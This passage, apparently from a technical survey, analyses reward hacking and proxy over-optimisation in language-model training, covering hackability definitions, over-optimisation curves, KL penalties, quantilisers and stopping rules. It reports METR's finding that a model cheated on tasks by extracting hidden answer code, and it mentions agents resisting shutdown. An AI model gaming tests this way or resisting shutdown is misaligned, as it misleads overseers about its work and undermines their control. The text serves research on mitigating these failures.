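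"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower. As a rule of thumb, leaving out details is safe if all the omitted details together matter no more than any one of those that remain.

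Getting the weights wrong can be as risky as leaving rooms out. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen.

Even the safe cases stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy omits only the kitchen, and a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, leaving the other rooms dirty. It earns 0.5 on average on both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

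Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them rates every policy the same. The same holds if we consider only policies that come close to the proxy's maximum. If there is only a finite list of policies, there is always a useful reward that differs from the true one and is still safe. A language model falls under the first case because training can shift its probabilities by tiny amounts.

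The result also applies when a developer replaces a graded goal with a pass mark. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy. Suppose the true goal gives a summary full marks up to 100 words, falling steadily to zero at 200, while the proxy gives full marks up to 120 words and none beyond. If each policy always writes summaries of one length, the two rules never rank policies in opposite orders, though the proxy produces more ties. The rankings can reverse when a policy varies its length. A policy that always writes 121 words earns 0.79 on the true goal and 0 on the proxy, while one that writes 100 words half the time and 200 the other half averages 0.5 on both.

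Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever encounter that pair. They mention experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-built proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so the danger is common but not universal. They also suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward differs by less than some small amount. That would suit vague goals, for which many close comparisons have no settled answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but at one point applies it to just two policies, the reference policy and the one that maximises the current proxy. This narrower test resembles Actual Balance, which also compares the start with where optimisation leads.

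### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to make the optimiser hold every omitted feature constant. The proxy can then match true utility in every state the optimiser is allowed to reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the world changes by itself. If the proxy omits the height of a tree growing in a garden, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

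The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the features that currently bring the most true utility per unit of resource. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little of the budget spent on y brings four times as much true utility as the same amount spent on x, so the proxy should switch to y. If the agent never wastes resources and moves slowly enough for people to react, each stage increases true utility. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The remedies can be combined by using a proxy made of the most and least valuable features at the margin and holding everything else constant, which leads to the best attainable state.

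Neth and the reviewer both object that this scheme requires the designer to know which features bring the most true utility. To know that, the designer must already be able to measure true utility, and would then have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once is more practical, but Neth notes that they may all omit the same unmeasured feature.

Neth argues that consistent preferences don't protect against a bad proxy, because an agent maximising a bad proxy also satisfies decision theory's axioms of consistency. This answers decision theorists who might say that nobody needs to write down a utility function, since an agent whose preferences satisfy those axioms acts as if it were maximising one.

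A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, try to build a better proxy, and repeat. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how large it is. It may never reach the best state, and it may achieve nothing if the decline begins at once, but it limits the damage. Researchers have also developed versions of early stopping with guarantees.

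Stopping in time is difficult in practice. The harm may be delayed, or may fall on features nobody is measuring. True utility may also drop for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and a capable agent may resist being switched off. When the goal is vague, it may also be unsettled whether a small step made things better or worse, and a long series of such steps can lead to a clearly bad result. Comparing each new version of an assistant with the original as well as with its predecessor makes this slow decline easier to notice.

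## Over-optimisation measured in reward models

A developer who wants to stop optimising before the true value falls has to measure that value, which is expensive with human judges. Small differences in quality show up only after many comparisons, and plotting the whole curve means repeating those comparisons at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model as the judge and treated its scores as the true goal. A fixed score that stands in for the true goal is called a gold reward. Because it takes little compute, they could track it alongside the proxy's score while they optimised a policy against the proxy.

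### The experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as the winner. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. To compare reward models, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and they measured the gold reward in standard deviations.

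As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. (KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so d is closer to a distance in the ordinary sense.) The gold reward R closely followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

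The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data. Roughly, α describes the gain from optimisation and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

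Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are illustrative, not fitted. For n = 1,000, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence of 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten draws already give 83% of the largest possible gain. Going past the peak at 147 draws to 1,000 loses only 5% of that gain, because the curve is nearly flat around its top. Overshooting does much more harm with a worse proxy. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 0.5 after about six draws, and the whole gain is lost by 147 draws.

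For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the constants can move it a long way. Lowering β to 0.4, for example, moves it to about 20 nats. A developer who estimated the constants from a short training run could easily misjudge when to stop.

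Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

### Why a KL budget does not carry over between methods

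Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and to over-optimise by the same amount. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the reference policy already writes, so its divergence grows with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

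Ten nats of KL divergence under one method are therefore not comparable to ten nats under the other. Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change could alter behaviour a lot while adding few nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold but reached a higher peak gold reward.

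### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were better proxies. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the improvement came entirely from a smaller β. If β mostly reflects the extremal mechanism, as Gao and colleagues believe, larger reward models are more reliable on responses unlike those in their training data.

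More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over one set of comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. There was some weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. This would be useful if it holds up, because developers can measure that loss without a gold reward.

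The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. The larger policy therefore did not appear to find the proxy's faults sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

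Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, a larger λ made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, and for reasons they could not explain, this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

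Another option is to pause, collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Suppose a developer does this in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout. The total gold reward is then

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, splitting the training into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It must fail at some point, because it predicts that the gold reward grows without limit as the number of rounds increases.

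### What a gold reward leaves out

The gold reward is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy of 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a rambling description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, which is over-optimisation as anyone would recognise it. But best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment counts this as a recovery, though most people would call it another wrong answer. (Single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.)

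The researchers acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Stiennon's team had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges, so the general pattern does not depend on a synthetic gold reward, though the exact curves might. All the models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model and the proxies may also have made the same errors, which would make the proxies look safer than they are. Results looked similar in a second setting, where models answered questions by browsing the web.

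The gold model also gives every response an exact score, even where a vague goal would not determine one. The curves show how well a proxy matches one exact standard under optimisation pressure, but not what happens when people's judgements do not define an exact standard.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

Since the trouble comes from a faulty reward model, a developer might hope to avoid it by not training one. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy straight from comparisons. It uses the same loss that Stiennon's team used for their reward model, but puts

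λ log(probability now ÷ probability under the reference policy)

in place of the reward. A response's implicit reward is thus a measure of how much likelier the policy has become to write it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of λ. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward to judge whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

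All three methods produced the familiar hump, in which allowing more KL divergence first improved the summaries and then made them worse. With a small λ, most runs peaked just a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest held up better. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and this result therefore does not contradict what Gao and colleagues found about policy size.

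Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4 win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and Gao's best-of-n curve has that form. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

A developer watching the usual training statistics would have missed the decline. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the winner of a comparison had no discernible relation to the quality of the summaries. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

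Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two comparisons, one favouring A over B and the other favouring B over A. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, any new policy that does the same minimises the DPO loss. That includes a policy that writes each half the time, and one that writes each 1% of the time and spends the other 98% on a third response that nobody has judged. Vague goals could easily produce such contradictions. If one labeller prefers a 140-word summary and another prefers a 120-word one, the DPO loss favours treating the two alike but doesn't limit the probability of any other response.

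### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. When N is large, the best of N draws averages about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. This limits the gain in two ways.

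1. A policy that may move K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, so it gains at most √(2K) standard deviations.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data contain information about roughly 2pM relevant ones. Picking the best of those gains about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations.

The lower of the two limits determines the outcome. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound. They construct this set by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses.

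They therefore advise increasing the budget K at the same rate as log(pM). Slower growth wastes information in the data, and faster growth risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, that means about ten times as many draws. The advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the theory doesn't determine the constants precisely.

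The law also implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Between 600 comparisons and 300,000, the square root of log M rises by only 40%.

Unlike Gao's curves, the formula levels off and never turns down. The proofs assume an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given everything the comparisons reveal. Optimising harder against such a proxy may stop raising the gold reward, but it does not lower it on average. In this model, any decline must come from a trained reward model falling short of the ideal.

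To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen family, so gold and proxy no longer shared an architecture. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found, for each proxy, the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. They checked how this value of n rose with M.

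For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different statistically from √log M. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M. The experiments therefore rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is weaker.

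The researchers repeated the experiment with noisy labels. They chose the winner of each comparison at random, with a probability that depended on the gap in gold reward, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response. This changed about a third of the labels. Peak gold reward still followed the same form of law, though less tightly, with the fits explaining between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% without noise. The theory predicts this, because errors average out over enough comparisons and noise affects the constant but not the form. The result is reassuring about careless labellers but less informative about borderline cases, because every response still had an exact gold reward for the noisy labels to average towards.

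The fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the part of the law about data more directly than the advice on K. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and used no human labels. They used only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses to imitate an ideal KL-penalised policy. However, gold rewards for the four prompts they examined were visibly skewed, so the law seems to hold even when rewards depart somewhat from the normal distribution it assumes.

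### Scoring a model that cheats

Evaluators of frontier models have no gold reward, and they may have to decide for themselves how much to trust a high score. In an assessment published in June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

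The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

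Passing a task's tests is a proxy for doing the task, and in this evaluation the two differed widely. Gao and colleagues could measure such a gap directly with their gold model, whereas METR's estimate depended on a scoring rule and on how much of the cheating METR caught. The evaluation does not show that further training made the model worse at real tasks, because METR tested a finished model and did not vary the amount of optimisation. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. In a later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

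## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

A developer who can't repair a proxy can still optimise it less. They can penalise movement away from the reference policy, cap how much more likely any response may become, or stop training early. Each method limits a quantity the developer can compute, such as a divergence or a number of draws, in the hope of limiting damage to the true goal, which nobody can compute. How well this works depends on what the developer knows about the proxy's errors.

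### The policy that a KL penalty aims at

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ λ) ÷ C,

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability from response A to response B. The average reward changes in proportion to the gap between their rewards. The penalty changes in proportion to λ times the gap between their values of log(new probability ÷ reference probability). At the optimum these two changes must cancel for every pair of responses, so reward − λ log(new ÷ reference) is the same for all of them. Rearranging gives the formula.

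If one summary scores a point higher than another, λ = 0.5 multiplies its relative odds by about 7.4, and λ = 0.1 by about 22,000. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ that limits optimisation enough for one reward model may be too low for another.

When the reward equals the true value, this shift can only help. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that the average true value is then at least as high as under the reference policy for every λ. For a faulty reward, it uses a simple split:

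reward = w × true value + (1 − w) × spurious feature.

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the optimum multiplies each response's probability by one factor for its true value and another for its spurious feature. A smaller λ strengthens both factors. The spurious feature's factor cancels out on average if the feature is independent of true value, but it can outweigh the factor for true value if the feature is largest among poor responses.

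The three-output example from the discussion of noisy proxies has this structure, with w = 0.6. The spurious score is 1.0 for the third output, which is rare and poor, and 0.2 and 0.3 for the other two. The table shows the formula's results for this example.

| λ | KL (nats) | Chance of the third output | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
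| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, most of the gain comes from replacing the second output with the best one. By λ = 0.035 the second output has almost disappeared, and the only way left to raise the reward is to write the third output more often. Lowering λ from there to 0.005 raises the average reward by just 0.015 and reduces the average true value by 0.31. The policy becomes worse than the reference policy once λ drops below about 0.0083.

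The KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, but the reward still determines the direction. This fits what Gao and colleagues found in their experiments, where the penalty acted like early stopping.

### Errors that get past the penalty

The third output does damage because its error depends on its true value. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the penalty works well. The score is X + Z, so its factor splits into one for the true value X and one for the error Z. The true values therefore have exactly the same distribution as they would with a perfect proxy and the same λ.

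Suppose X and Z both have mean zero and variance 1, and λ = 0.5. The optimum raises the average true value by 2 and the average error by 2. This takes 4 nats of KL divergence, whereas a perfect proxy would have achieved the same improvement with 2. Half of the divergence goes into raising the error, which does not lower the true value.

The result of Kwa and colleagues for independent, light-tailed errors and strict cut-offs has a counterpart here. If true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as λ approaches zero. (Strictly, the tails have to be thinner than an exponential distribution's, or else no optimum exists once λ is small.)

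The formula fails when the error is heavy-tailed. C is the average of exp(reward ÷ λ) over the reference policy's responses, and a heavy tail makes that average infinite for every λ, so for any policy we pick, another does better.

Kwa and colleagues show how to build such policies. Suppose the error exceeds any size z above 1 with probability 1/z³, so the reference policy makes errors above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy makes errors that large 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average error, and so its average score, is about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. A policy that makes errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, raising their average by 15 would require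 a divergence of at least 112 nats.

Raising the penalty weight λ doesn't stop a policy from exploiting rare, large errors in the proxy, because the penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors it exploits become rarer and larger. Nearly all the policy's responses are still ones the reference policy would have written, so its enormous proxy score brings almost no improvement in true value.

This shows that bad policies can score well under the penalty, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which might also raise true value. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy reaches that target, it can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or letting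 its ordinary responses get worse. In their toy model, letting ordinary responses get worse sacrifices less reward. A bounded reward would rule out heavy-tailed errors, though the bound can introduce other errors.

Their tests of two open reward models, described earlier, mostly pointed to light tails. They also considered a policy that would write the best-scoring string from their search 1% of the time. The reference chat model was so unlikely to write that string that the policy's KL divergence from that model would be 13.35 nats, for a gain in average reward of about 0.026. The evidence is limited because one reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous, the models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and a search can cover only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

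Kwa and colleagues think the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed most likely came from errors that depend on true value, though OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Even a mild-looking dependence between the error and the true value can stop stricter selection from raising the average true value. In one of their examples, true values are normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every true value, so the proxy is unbiased. But a mediocre response with a lucky error is far more likely to reach a very high score than an excellent response. Stricter selection therefore leaves almost only mediocre responses, and the average true value levels off. Their footnote gives the limit as 0, but with these numbers it is 1. A KL penalty leads to the same limit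 as λ shrinks.

### Quantilisers

The heavy-tailed policies above succeed by making a one-in-a-billion error ten million times as likely, which adds little to the KL divergence. A quantiliser prevents this directly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

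A quantiliser starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a person would take or the summaries a reference policy would write. It ranks these by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Every other output gets probability zero, except any that straddles the cut-off.

Suppose each output causes some amount of harm, which may be zero but not negative. No output's probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so

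expected harm = sum of (new probability × harm) ≤ sum of (base probability ÷ q × harm) = base harm ÷ q.

The proof does not use the proxy, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. Suppose one in 10,000 of a reference policy's summaries reveals a private telephone number. If a quantiliser picks from the top 1% of summaries, at most one in 100 of its summaries will reveal a number. If it picks from the top 0.01%, the bound offers no protection, because it allows every summary to reveal one.

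Limiting optimisation lowers the proxy score, and some of the lost score may have been real quality. If the scores are normally distributed, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67 and the top 0.01% average 3.96. Going from 1% to 0.01% therefore adds 1.3 standard deviations to the average score but multiplies the permitted harm by 100. A moderate q looks better unless the base distribution almost never leads to harm.

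A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy. The theorem is that no method can do better than a quantiliser if all we know about harm is that the base distribution does only a limited amount of it. We want expected harm to be at most 1/q times the base harm, wherever the harm lies. It might lie entirely in one output, so no output may become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantiliser gets the highest proxy score under that cap by raising the best-scoring outputs to the cap until the probabilities sum to 1.

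In the three-output example, a quantiliser with q = 0.51 picks the best output 96% of the time and the third output 4% of the time. The average true value is 0.88, slightly better than any KL penalty achieves there. The average falls to 0.80 with q = 0.1, and with q = 0.02 the quantiliser always picks the third output. The cap slows the move towards bad outputs, but a quantiliser will still pick a bad output if everything near the top of the ranking is bad.

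The bound is also weaker for a series of decisions. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent takes a certain action three days running, and the action has a one in 1,000 chance each day under the base distribution. The base chance of harm is then one in a billion. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses afresh each day could take the action on one day in 10, so the chance of harm could rise to one in 1,000, which is a million times the base chance rather than 100 times. Applying the quantiliser to whole three-day plans would restore the original bound, but a developer would need to rank and sample those plans.

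It is also unclear how to train a quantiliser. Forethought, a research organisation, describes this as an open problem in a reply to a reader of its newsletter.

### Choosing among responses after training

Best-of-n sampling gives much the same protection without any training. It returns one of n responses drawn from the reference policy, so its chance of returning any given response is at most n times that response's probability under the reference policy. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times the reference policy's. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee as sampling from the top 1% of the reference policy's responses.

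As n grows, though, best-of-n heads for the proxy's maximum. Two small changes to the last step prevent this:

- Draw many responses and pick at random from the best-scoring share, which approximates a quantiliser. In the three-output example, drawing 100 and picking from the best 50 gives an average true value of about 0.87.
- Draw many responses and pick one with probability proportional to exp(reward ÷ λ). As n grows, this approaches the KL-regularised optimum for that λ. With λ = 0.035 the average true value therefore settles near 0.86, whereas plain best-of-n takes it to 0.4.

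Both methods still require the developer to choose a share or λ, and a poor choice fails as it would in training. But the developer can change the setting overnight, or use a different one for each kind of request.

Selection after training also works better when people disagree about the goal. Suppose summary A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and summary B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 0.75 against 0.70, and a policy trained on those weights with a small λ will almost always write B. A user who gives accuracy 80% of the weight would rate A at 0.82 and B at 0.66, but the policy will almost never write A. A developer who had kept the reference policy could rescore its summaries with this user's weights and pick A. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls this loss a "capability tax" and proves that it occurs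 whenever λ is small enough and the two sets of weights favour different responses.

The comparison assumes the selector has the correct weights and a good response to choose from. Drawing many responses also takes time and money for every request, whereas most of the time and money for training is spent once. Where selection is too expensive, the paper's analysis supports a larger λ, which keeps the policy's output more varied and limits the damage from a faulty reward.

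### Stopping where the path turns

Early stopping limits the length of training. To stop at the right moment, a developer has to know why further training would start to do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Each list of frequencies is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so every reward function defines a direction in which reward rises fastest. The directions for the proxy and the true reward have some angle between them.

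Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Moving in that direction can lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the proxy reward is x and the true reward is x + y, so their gradients are 45 degrees apart. Policies must satisfy 2x + y ≤ 2 and y ≥ −1. Starting from (0, 0), training moves along the x-axis to (1, 0), and both rewards rise from 0 to 1. Training then follows the boundary 2x + y = 2, where each unit increase in x lowers y by two units. It ends at (1.5, −1), where the proxy has risen to 1.5 and the true reward has fallen to 0.5.

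If the true reward were x + 0.4y, the angle would be 22 degrees and the second leg would still increase the true reward a little. This is why better proxies are less prone to over-optimisation, and why over-optimisation tends to come late. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance.

The stopping rule uses this slowdown. Let θ be the largest angle that we think could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

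proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector).

The left-hand side determines the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. If that angle plus θ is less than 90 degrees, the next step increases every possible true reward. Otherwise, it might lower the true reward. In the example, the proxy's vector has length 1 and the second leg raises the proxy reward by 0.45 per unit of distance. With θ = 45 degrees the limit is 0.71, so training stops at (1, 0), but with θ = 22 degrees the limit is 0.37, so training continues.

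Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. They built proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. It lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward.

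The rule loses so much because it stops as soon as any reward within θ could fall, even if most would keep rising. It may also give no protection at all if the true angle is wider than θ. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or from a sample of expensive expert judgements. For a language model, the frequencies would be hard to work with, since each possible text so far counts as a separate situation.

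### A proxy that is reliable only at the start

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, rely on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which is easier to measure. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour they have in mind. With ordinary human drivers, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. Laidlaw et al. therefore require only that the correlation, ρ, be positive under the reference policy. Elsewhere the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount. They call it reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. A policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but is still above the reference policy's therefore doesn't count.

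Their guarantee replaces KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To calculate it, we divide each response's new probability by its reference probability, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's responses. If we measure gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) ÷ ρ.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the part that follows the true reward.

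In the three-output example, ρ is 0.88 under the reference policy, so the proxy would look good. For the policy trained with λ = 0.1, the bound guarantees an average true value of at least 0.80, and the actual value is 0.82. For λ = 0.005, it guarantees only 0.54, and the actual value is 0.55. A developer who knew ρ and the spread of true values under the reference policy could have predicted the danger without judging any responses from the new policy.

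The square in the χ² divergence also heavily penalises policies that exploit heavy-tailed errors. The policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion error to 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. The bound holds for any proxy with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed ones.

The penalty is closely linked to the stopping rule. Both methods compare the proxy's gain per unit of distance with the sine of the angle between proxy and true reward, though they measure distance differently. The correlation ρ is the cosine of that angle, so the sine is √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength as √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, which is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens.

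Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare how often the two policies end up in each situation and what they do there, rather than just their choices of action in each situation. One unusual action, such as switching off a safety alarm, may barely alter a comparison of action choices but lead to situations that the reference policy never encounters. The distinction matters less for an assistant that writes a single summary, because its response doesn't affect which request it receives.

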